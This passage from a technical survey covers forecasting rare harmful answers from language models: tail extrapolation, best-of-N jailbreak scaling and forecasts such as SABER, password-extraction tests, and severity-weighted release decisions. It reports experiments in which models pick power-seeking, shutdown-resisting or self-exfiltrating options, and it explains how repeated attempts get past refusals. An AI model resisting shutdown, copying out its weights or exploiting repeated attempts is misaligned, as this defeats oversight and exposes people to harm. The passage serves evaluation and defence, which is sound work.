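If 100,000 carers each write their own version, the version that fails most often will get callous advice about one time in eight, although hardly any tested version fails more than 1% of the time. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be 99% instead of 4.6%.

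The evaluator can also use the line in reverse to estimate what share of prompts fail at least half the time, which here is about one in 47 million. Jones and colleagues call the share of prompts above such a threshold the behaviour frequency. They also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. To do this, they randomly draw failure probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

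### Results on dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and split them into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit that uses all the scores instead of the top ten.

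The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by no more than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. However, most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence, which is so small that even a large relative error can be tiny in absolute terms. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

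Angell and colleagues object to using a fixed sentence because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt. When the highest failure probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. However, these deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and an answer can contain a key word without being useful.

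### Choices about power and self-preservation

In a second set of tests in the same paper, closer to value-laden prompts, Jones and colleagues kept each question fixed and varied the system prompt. They did this because companies often adapt a model to their product with a system prompt, and any of these prompts might make the model more likely to choose badly.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and education. The prompts varied in tone, specificity and reliance on examples. The model then answered two-option questions: 41 on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) and 33 on self-exfiltration (moving its own weights or other important information elsewhere). In one case, the system prompt described a matter-of-fact adviser on international trade law, and the question asked whether the model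 would rather help a government agency by analysing data for existing policies or by creating new ones. Creating new policies counted as power-seeking. Another question asked whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for updates.

The failure probability was the probability the model gave to the misaligned option. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 system prompts and used the results to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They made forecasts for single questions and for random sets of ten, combining the ten probabilities by mean, geometric mean or minimum. An absolute error of 0.05 means the forecast was off by five percentage points. A log error of 0.06 means it was off by a factor of about 1.15, and a log error of 0.19 by a factor of about 1.55.

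| Forecast | Absolute error, Gumbel-tail | Absolute error, log-normal | Log error, Gumbel-tail | Log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single questions | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Single questions with no probability above 0.5 in the test | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Sets of ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The middle row is the most useful to a developer because it covers questions for which no tested system prompt had yet made the model prefer the misaligned option. Errors in that row are about three times as large as the overall errors. Easy cases, where the highest probability in the test was already near 1 and had little room to rise, probably lower the overall average error. On sets of ten questions, the Gumbel-tail method had slightly larger absolute errors than the log-normal fit, but its forecasts were too low only 22% of the time, compared with 80%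 for the log-normal fit.

For 90,000 system prompts, increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 reduced the log error on single questions from 0.072 to 0.042.

It was harder to forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11, so if the forecast was one system prompt in 100,000, the true rate could easily be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The log-normal fit was off by 4.1 orders of magnitude. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the Gumbel-tail error on the log scale, but a developer with that many test sets could combine them into one larger test.

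Jones and colleagues caution that they used a fairly small set of synthetic multiple-choice questions, and that a model might act differently when it can answer freely. In the Reddit dilemmas discussed earlier, models often gave different verdicts when they no longer had to choose from a list. Some of the options counted as misaligned also may not break a sensible written standard. The agency offered to let the model help write new policies, so accepting isn't clearly an attempt to gain power.

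The same design would suit a moral dilemma, though these questions aren't dilemmas themselves. An evaluator could keep the carer's message fixed, vary the system prompt using prompts for products such as a dementia charity's helpline or a bank's assistant, and forecast the highest failure probability among all the products that might use the model.

### Forecasting without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues use a simpler forecast that needs no assumption about the shape of the tail across prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a failure probability of τ or less. If n new prompts come independently from the same population, then

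P(worst-query risk is above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The estimate of F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose failure probability is at or below τ. If three of 2,300 tested prompts have a failure probability above 10%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does too is 1 − (1 − 3/2,300)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 73%.

Their data were the failure probabilities from their wording experiment, which covered 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 in total. A judge assessed each answer as a whole, so these probabilities cover harmful answers in any wording rather than one fixed sentence. They put a random 30% of the rewrites in a test set and the rest in a deployment set. The forecasts matched the deployment set well at a range of thresholds.

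This test was easy because a random split usually puts rewrites of the same request in both sets. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request land in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. The split therefore tested the forecast on new wordings of familiar requests rather than on new requests. Keeping all rewrites of each request in the same set would have made the test harder and more informative. The deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for sets up to 900 times larger.

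The method can't forecast failure probabilities higher than the highest one in the test. For any τ above that, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, so the forecast is zero even for a billion prompts. By the rule of three, 2,300 prompts with none above τ are compatible with up to 0.13% of all prompts being above it. If the share were 0.13%, 10,000 new prompts would almost certainly include one. An evaluator can rely on the simple count for thresholds that several tested prompts exceed, but needs a fitted line or some other assumption for higher thresholds.

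### When the test lacks a kind of question

A straight line through the ten highest scores is useful only if the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the highest-scoring test prompts. Suppose one carer in 10,000 mentions that the father was violent, and the model gives half of them callous advice. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such message. If it contains none, the ten highest scores will come from ordinary messages, and the line might forecast a worst-query risk of 13% among 100,000 prompts. But about ten of those prompts will mention violence, so the true risk is at least 50%. The ten scores could still lie close to the line, so a good fit would not reveal the error.

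Schwarzer and Niekum found forecasts that were too low on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast of the highest score was too low on average. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the actual value.

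An offensive first word is a crude measure, and the messages came from a single collection, so the result doesn't show that forecasts about moral advice would also be too low. But it conflicts with the earlier tests, where most errors were overestimates. A plausible explanation is that Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a given substance from the same instructions, which probably made them fairly uniform. Real messages are more varied, and questions from carers would be too.

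The line can also fail when the test contains every kind of prompt. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they level off. Another curve may fix this. For example, the generalized Pareto distribution can describe tails where extreme values are more common than the Gumbel method assumes. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no curve helps when a dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test.

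They propose changing the model instead, by training it until the line forecasts its highest scores well. They tried this on a small Qwen3 model whose system prompt contained a password and instructions never to reveal it. Most of the users' messages were moderately hard attempts to extract the password. A few were much stronger attacks, which usually appeared in a deployment of 891 messages but not in a test of 44. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

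But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. An early version of the method improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of revealing the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only the adjustments to individual scores that would reduce risk. A variant designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat messages. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements they didn't use in training.

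### Changes in who asks, and copied questions

Both forecasting methods assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small beta test, but people may ask different things later. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot helped someone decide to leave a parent, more users may ask about doing the same.

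Two populations of prompts can be almost identical and still have very different tails of failure probabilities. Adding two very failure-prone prompts per million hardly changes the population, but it largely determines how failure-prone the worst prompt among a million is. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two common measures of the difference between populations can be arbitrarily small while the gap between the highest scores is arbitrarily large. In the password experiment, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack more than quadrupled the squared forecast error.

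If the evaluator can defend a limit on how much more common high-risk prompts will be after release, they can adjust the forecast to account for the increase. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if such prompts will be at most ten times as common, the evaluator can forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the carer example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 13% to 26%. The adjusted figure is still a forecast, not a guaranteed upper limit.

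The prompts also have to be independent. If 100,000 messages consist of 1,000 different ones, each sent 100 times, the worst-query risk is the risk expected from 1,000 prompts, about 1% rather than 13%. If the ten highest scores in a test set all come from rewrites of a single message, the line reflects that message rather than the range of things carers ask. Someone who rewords a request after every refusal also breaks the independence assumption, because each new prompt depends on the last answer. Jones and colleagues considered only users who don't adapt in this way.

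### Errors in the failure probabilities

The line uses the ten highest estimates in the test, and some of these may be high only by luck. Suppose that all 1,000 versions of the carer's question have the same failure probability, 0.1%, and the evaluator draws 100 answers to each. About 95 versions will show at least one failure, and about five of those will show two. The ten highest estimates will be roughly five at 2% and five at 1%. A line through them forecasts a worst-query risk of about 18% among 100,000 prompts, although the true value is 0.1%.

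To avoid this, the evaluator can use the two-round sampling described earlier and fit the line only to the second-round estimates. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by sampling less from prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or by using importance sampling. However, importance sampling may miss a kind of failure and place a dangerous prompt far down the ranking. A judge that keeps making the same mistake can also push harmless prompts into the top ten.

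Estimates of zero are another difficulty, because a probability of zero has no finite score. In the experiment with whole answers, Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from 100 to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. If a model rarely gives carers harmful advice, almost every estimate might still be zero even with 500 answers per prompt.

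### How uncertain the forecast is

Jones and colleagues give no interval around their forecasts and list uncertainty estimates as future work. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the error in the best case, where the line is exactly right, the test is representative and every failure probability is known exactly. With ten scores and a deployment about 20 times the size of the test, the typical error is as large as that from reading the line at 25 times too many or too few prompts.

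In the carer example, the forecast for 20,000 prompts, based on 1,000 tested ones, would be 6.6%. A typical error in either direction would make the forecast about 0.8% or 21%. Some of this error is unavoidable because the worst prompt in deployment depends on which prompts people happen to send. This chance variation alone has the same effect as changing the number of prompts by a factor of about 3.6.

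The forecasts tend to be too high even when the line is exactly right. At the sizes in the password experiment, the average forecast is the value expected for 2.7 times as many prompts. The bias comes from how the method assigns shares to the ten scores and fits the line. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove it and reduce the typical error from a factor of 25 to about 15. Using more than ten scores usually reduces the error further, but also brings in more common prompts, where a straight line may no longer fit. In their later work on WildChat, they used the top 50 of 250 scores.

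Statisticians have developed intervals for similar problems. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) estimates values near or beyond the largest one observed, and gives intervals for the tail's parameters that become accurate as the sample grows. It concerns time series in general, not language models. Such an interval would account for random variation in the sample, but not for carers whose situations never appeared in the test.

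A more direct check is to forecast something the evaluator can measure. An evaluator with 20,000 tested prompts could fit the line to 1,000 of them, compare the forecast with the worst result among the other 19,000, and repeat this with different groups of 1,000. If the forecasts are usually too low over that range, there is little reason to trust them over a longer one.

The published tests extrapolate less far than a large deployment would require. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 900. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, about twice as far on a logarithmic plot, although they argue that forecasting for billions of prompts would require only slightly more extrapolation on such a plot. A set that large is also far more likely to include rare kinds of question that no tested prompt resembles.

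## How repeated-attempt attacks exploit the tail

A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 is fairly safe from someone who asks once, but not from someone who asks thousands of times and needs only one answer. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) built an attack on this weakness in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. In a *best-of-N attack*, the attacker tries a request up to N times and keeps any attempt that succeeds. The attacker doesn't have to understand the model, because any failure probability above zero is sufficient if N is large enough.

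The experiments on this attack all use harmful requests, not moral dilemmas. An attempt succeeds when the model gives an unacceptable answer, so each attempt's chance of success equals the model's failure probability.

### One request, many attempts

If the attempts are independent, all N miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so, as with aggregate risk,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.001, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is 50% after 693 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. If p is ten times smaller, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

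Benchmarks contain many requests, and each has its own failure probability. The expected value of *ASR@N*, the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts, is therefore the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Suppose a benchmark has three groups of equal size, with failure probabilities of one in 10, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000:

| Attempts per request | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | ASR@N |
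|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The first group accounts for 99% of the mean failure probability, but all growth after 100 attempts comes from requests that looked almost perfectly safe at the start. A forecast for large N therefore depends on how many requests have very small failure probabilities, which a short test measures least accurately.

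This averaging also explains why Hughes and colleagues' early results followed a *power law* for most models rather than exponential decay. For a single request, the chance of having no success decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every attempt. Under a power law, the share of requests with no success so far shrinks much more slowly, by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts.

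Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed those data, which cover 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They confirmed that each request followed the exponential formula. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the share of requests with a failure probability below ε is proportional to εᵇ for small ε. If b is 0.3, the share of requests below one in 10,000 is half the share below one in 1,000. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer are mostly those with a failure probability below about 1/N, so each tenfold increase in attempts halves their number.

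One model, Llama 3 8B, failed faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so there were no nearly safe requests to slow the rise in failures.

### Forecasting with SABER

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so several groups have tried to forecast ASR@N from fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues call their method SABER. It assumes that failure probabilities across requests follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

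pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹.

The parameter α controls how many requests have failure probabilities near zero. A small α means a large number of them.

The evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Working from the counts is better than treating each observed rate as exact. Suppose each attempt on a request has a 0.002 probability of success. Then 100 attempts have an 82% chance of producing no successes, and an evaluator who recorded the rate as zero would forecast no successes in 1,000 attempts, when the chance of at least one is 86%.

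For large N, the Beta assumption gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The shortfall from 100% is thus a power law with exponent α. Since the evaluator has already measured ASR@n, dividing one shortfall by the other removes C and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored formula:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3. The shortfall after 100 attempts is 60%, and (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.3 is about 0.50, so the shortfall after 1,000 attempts should be about 30%, which gives a forecast of about 70% for ASR@1,000. If the evaluator knows only that α lies between 0.25 and 0.35, the forecast ranges from 66% to 73%.

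A larger α makes the attack succeed sooner. In the same example, reaching 95% would take about 396,000 attempts per request with α at 0.3 and about 6,300 with α at 0.6. One passage in Feng and colleagues' paper mistakenly describes a small α as the sign of rapid growth.

The exponent varies between attack methods, so a method that does worse on the first attempt can do better later. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons against GPT-4.1-mini, the initially weaker method had overtaken the stronger one by the fifteenth attempt. In Nguyen and colleagues' original test, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after they changed how many answers each method could collect and how one of the methods searched. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts.

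### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true rates, then forecast ASR@1,000 from 100 of these attempts drawn at random. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method that treats observed rates as exact. The paper's introduction gives SABER's mean error as 1.25, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

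These errors look small partly because most of the true rates were close to 100%. In one case, the forecast was 96.4% and the true rate 98.7%, an error of 2.3 points. But the forecast share of requests without a success was 3.6%, nearly three times the true share of 1.3%. The forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two, whereas an evaluator would prefer forecasts that err on the high side.

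The test extrapolated from 100 attempts to 1,000, using the same requests, attack and judge. It is good evidence that such predictions work under stable conditions, but weaker evidence about a million attempts. The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. It failed in the other three, where too many requests had observed rates near 0 or 1.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar fit a few months earlier, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They compared it with the older method of fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes, and showed why such a line can predict poorly when it is based on a short test. Suppose the shortfall after N attempts is the sum of two power laws, 0.8/N + 0.1/N^0.1. It is 90% after one attempt and 16% after ten. A line through those two points predicts 0.5%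 after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5.1%, because the second term falls so slowly that it eventually dominates. The early attempts mostly measure the easy requests, which have little influence on the later part of the curve.

To learn more about that later part, Kazdan and colleagues suggest using more of the available samples on requests that have seldom or never failed. Unlike the straight-line method, their fit can handle different numbers of attempts per request.

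### Requests that never fail

Under a Beta distribution, every request has a failure probability above zero, so each will fail with enough attempts and ASR@N approaches 100%. The example above would reach 85% after 10,000 attempts and 96% after a million.

In practice, some requests may never succeed. A separate filter might block them before they reach the model, or a top-k cut-off might remove every opening that leads to a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case. If a share π of requests never fails and the rest follow a Beta distribution, then

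ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α)),

which levels off at 1 − π. Suppose ASR@100 is again 40%, a quarter of the requests can never fail, and the others have an α of 0.3. ASR@N would be about 57% after 1,000 attempts and 73% after a million, and it would never exceed 75%. The ordinary formula with the same α predicts 70% and 96%. Fitting a Beta distribution to these data would probably give a different α, since the fit would have to explain the extra zeros somehow, but it would still predict an eventual 100%.

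A short test can't settle which version is right. A request with a failure probability of one in 100,000 has a 99.9% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts, so it looks the same as one that can never fail. A developer who knows that a filter blocks certain requests outright can use that knowledge to set π. Without that knowledge, it would be a mistake to assume that some requests are perfectly safe because they passed 100 attempts.

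### The dispute over the curve

Researchers disagree about whether the shortfall follows a power law at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it can switch to exponential decay. In their account, the outcome depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the shortfall follows a power law. If even the safest request has a failure probability above some floor, the shortfall for large N is approximately

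constant × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where μ is above zero and grows with the floor, and ν depends on how many requests lie close to it. The exponential term eventually dominates. With a floor of 10%, roughly what they estimate for Llama-3.2-3B under a strong attack, each further attempt removes at least a tenth of the remaining shortfall.

They tested open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on two sets of harmful requests. Without an attack, the success rate grew slowly with repeated sampling. With strong attacks on several of the models, the shortfall's decline resembled exponential decay. Their calculations could not track it below about one in 1,000, so the plots show only the start of the proposed exponential range.

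*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects both the fixed power law and the explanation for the exponential stretch. Biroli's model implies that failure probabilities across requests are approximately log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution, so the shortfall shrinks more steeply as attempts accumulate. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. At an exponent of 2, ten times as many attempts would reduce the shortfall a hundredfold.

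Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponential curves. After enough attempts, only the request with the lowest failure probability still contributes much, so the average follows that request's curve. He checked this by drawing random subsets of his requests. Each subset followed the steepening curve until its hardest request dominated the average, which happened later in larger subsets.

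The invented example below shows how much the choice of curve matters. Each cell gives the share of requests with no successful attempt, and the three columns agree up to 1,000 attempts. The log-normal column has a median failure probability of roughly one in 370, and the last column has a floor of one in 10,000.

| Attempts per request | Power law, α = 0.3 | Log-normal | Power law with a floor |
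|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 2% | 0.0005% |

An evaluator with data up to 1,000 attempts might reasonably choose any of these curves. Someone who chose the power law when the log-normal was correct would overestimate the model's safety. This could explain why SABER tends to forecast too low, though that tendency may have other causes.

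Biroli's evidence for the log-normal is fairly good within its range. He fitted his model to answers from two small Qwen models, using 100 altered versions of each request and 300 answers to each version, and forecast the results of trying up to 10,000 versions once each. The fit used 30,000 answers per request, so the test doesn't show that a small sample would be enough. His forecasts of the shortfall were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the difference, even though his model has five parameters and the Beta distribution has two, because his model also did better on requests he had left out of the fit.

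There are also reasons for caution. Most of Biroli's experiments altered the requests inside the model rather than changing their text, and he adjusted the alterations so that typical success rates were between 1% and 5%. When humans checked answers from one model, only 14% of those flagged by his main judge were harmful. For a stricter judge, the figure was 79%, and the forecasts also held up with its labels. But the exponential stretch began at about 100 attempts with the first judge, and its predicted start with the stricter one was about 20,000. An evaluator who saw only the first curve could wrongly attribute the early start to the language model rather than to the judge.

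Researchers would need many more requests, as well as more attempts, to tell these explanations apart. If the exponential stretch starts later when they add new requests of the same type, Biroli's explanation is probably right. If it always starts at the same number of attempts, the requests may have a real floor, as Halder and colleagues propose. A fixed exponent over several tenfold increases in attempts would support the Beta distribution, and a curve that levels off would suggest that some requests never fail. Publishing the count for every request would help, because the average curve alone doesn't show the distribution in dispute. People also need to check the answers, since a few false alarms among the hardest requests could change the end of the curve.

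The explanations may also each hold in different conditions. A strong attack on a weak model could raise every request's failure probability well above zero, while ordinary repetition against a well-trained model leaves many requests' probabilities near zero.

### Asking again until the model agrees

The same statistics apply to people who are not attacking the model. Many chatbots have a button that regenerates an answer. A carer who has already decided to leave may press it until the model endorses the decision, and then stop. The carer is selecting from the tail of the response distribution, even without altering the question or trying to get round any safeguard.

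Users who regenerate until the model agrees with them can face a risk far above the failure probability. Suppose 2% of a model's answers tell the carer to leave. Three quarters of these say to arrange care first, which the written standard allows. The other quarter, 0.5% of all answers, say to go tonight, which it doesn't allow. A carer who reads one answer has a 0.5% chance of getting this unacceptable advice, but one who regenerates until the model says to leave has a 25% chance. Even with a limit of 20 answers, the chance is about 8%, or 17 times the risk from a single answer.

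To estimate this risk, an evaluator would have to label both what each answer recommends and whether it is acceptable. The risk to a determined user depends on the share of unacceptable answers among those that endorse the wish. This share can be high even when the model's overall failure rate is very low, especially if the model usually argues carefully against leaving but answers carelessly when it occasionally agrees.

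Asking again isn't always harmful. If both answers to a dilemma are acceptable, a user can keep the one they prefer, as they might choose between two friends' advice. A user who reads all the answers may also learn that the model has no settled view. Asking again is dangerous when the user ignores the answers that disagree and treats the last one as independent support.

Nguyen and colleagues' test of unaltered harmful requests is the closest experiment to ordinary regeneration, though it isn't evidence about moral advice. When Llama 2-7B answered each of the 50 requests once, it gave no harmful answers according to any of the three judges. In the 100-answer test described earlier, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to one of the judges. The temperature was the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models, and had not been raised to provoke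 failures.

The two results are compatible. If every request had a failure probability of 0.7%, ASR@100 would be 50%, but a single pass through 50 requests would have a 70% chance of finding no failures.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula for N attempts assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with the same failure probability p. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which an attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. A carer who argues with the model instead of regenerating the answer also breaks this assumption, because the next answer depends on the argument. The failure probability might rise with every message if the model is sycophantic, or fall if it becomes more careful.

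Attempts can also be correlated because they share a wording. Suppose half of the possible wordings of a request have a failure probability of 0.002 and the other half never fail, so the average is 0.001. A thousand attempts with independently chosen wordings have the usual 63% chance of at least one failure. A thousand attempts that all use one randomly chosen wording have only a 43% chance, because half the time that wording never fails.

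Biroli gives the general formula. With N wordings and M answers to each, the chance of success on one request is

1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ.

When M is 1, this reduces to the simple formula, with p replaced by its average over wordings. When M is larger, this kind of correlation can only lower the chance of success for the same average p and total number of answers. In the extreme case, a service always returns a stored answer to a repeated question, so a thousand attempts give the user the same chance of success as one.

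*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, also argues that published results shouldn't merge repeated near-duplicates, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier answers into one curve, because each produces a different curve. The survey recommends reporting results per attempt as well as in total, how varied the attempts were, the confidence intervals, and what happened after an early success.

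### What defences change

A limit on retries reduces N. If p is 0.001, allowing ten attempts instead of a thousand cuts the chance of success from 63% to 1%. The limit helps much less with requests on which the model often fails. In the benchmark with three groups, a limit of ten still leaves an ASR of 22%, nearly all of it from the group with p at 0.1. A limit also works only if the provider can tell that the attempts are part of the same attack.

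Monitoring across attempts lets a provider use an attacker's failures as evidence of an attack. At a success probability of 0.001 per attempt, an attacker fails an average of 999 times before the first success, and each failure may look unremarkable alone. If the provider steps in after 50 similar refused requests, the attacker has about a 5% chance of having succeeded by then. Monitoring is harder for moral advice, where the unsuccessful attempts produce kind replies rather than refusals. A carer who has regenerated the same answer ten times is also more likely to be desperate than malicious, so showing them how to reach a person who can help seems better than blocking them.

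A second model that checks every answer lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If it catches nine in ten unacceptable answers at random, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%, though 10,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%. If the checker always misses one kind of answer, such as polite advice to abandon someone, it offers no protection against that kind, regardless of the number of attempts.

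Biroli's model implies that, for the same typical level of safety, a wider spread of failure probabilities makes a language model weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many, because some requests remain almost impossible to break. This trade-off resembles the one between the even and patchy models. For moral advice, a wider spread would be worse overall, because it exposes people who ask only once to harmful answers.

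## Judging a deployment by the estimate

A failure probability of two in 100,000 might be acceptable for a website that generates birthday poems but far too high for a suicide helpline. To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to multiply the estimate by the number of answers the model will give, allow for how much harm each failure does, and compare the result with a limit. The developer should set both this limit and the standard for an unacceptable answer before seeing any results.

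### From a rate to a decision

Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot for people who look after a parent with dementia, and expects it to answer two million opening messages a month. Before the launch, it tests how often the model advises someone to leave without arranging any care. Nobody can use the resulting estimate properly without these details:

| Detail | In the example |
|---|---|
| Prompt population | 400,000 opening messages, chosen at random from past users who agreed to this |
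| Settings | The product's own system prompt and temperature, with one answer per message |
| Judge | A language model, with two people checking every flag |
| Result | 8 confirmed failures |
| 95% interval | 0.9 to 3.9 failures per 100,000 answers |
| Extrapolation | From 400,000 answers to two million a month |

Multiplying the rates by the expected traffic gives the number of people who would get this advice:

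| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 answers | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Failures a month | 17 | 40 | 79 |

If the company's limit is 100 failures a month, the model passes even at the high rate. If the limit is 10, it fails even at the low rate. If the limit is 50, the interval is too wide to decide. Even if the central rate is exactly right, the company would need about four million answers, ten times as many, to bring the high figure below 50.

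It could instead start with a quarter of the traffic. At 500,000 answers a month, the range would be 4 to 20, well below the limit. Each user would still face the same risk, though, so this helps only if the limit applies to the number of people harmed.

This range doesn't allow for failures that the judge misses. If a check with planted answers suggests that the judge catches four in five failures, the figures rise to 22, 50 and 99. The traffic forecast may be wrong too, and twice as many users would mean twice as many failures.

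### Weighting by severity

Suppose the same 400,000 answers included 60 insults and no encouragement of suicide. The company gives an insult 1 point, advice to leave without care 20 points and encouragement of suicide 1,000 points.

| Kind of failure | Points each | Low, per month | Central, per month | High, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1 | 229 | 300 | 386 |
| Leaving without care | 20 | 17 | 40 | 79 |
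| Encouraging suicide | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total points | | 569 | 1,100 | 16,966 |

Nearly 90% of the high total comes from the suicide row, where the test found no failures and the high figure of 15 is the rule-of-three limit. Adding the three high figures slightly overstates the total, because all three rates are unlikely to be that high at once, but the suicide row alone contributes 15,000 points.

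With a limit of 5,000 points, the company can't decide. If it had given encouragement of suicide 100 points instead of 1,000, the high total would be about 3,500 and the model would pass. If the company set a separate limit for each kind of failure, it wouldn't have to say how many insults are as bad as one encouragement of suicide. It would also see where it needs more testing. To show that the model would encourage suicide less than once a month, the company would need about six million answers with no cases.

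*Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark that uses severity weights. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote the criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them. Each good or harmful behaviour is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

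If an evaluator adds such points, good behaviour can cancel out harm in the total. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on tests by Transluce, describes replies that urge a user to seek support but also supply the suicide-related writing the user asked for. An evaluator who wants to count unacceptable answers should label such a reply by its harmful part alone.

### What developers and outside groups measure

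In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Another framework, SIM-VAIL, combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six intentions to create 30 user profiles, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

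Few published figures come from real traffic. Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's count of users who mention a suicide plan or intent. That count shows how many people are in danger, but not how often ChatGPT answers them badly. The table compares these measurements with Anthropic's study of personal guidance, described earlier.

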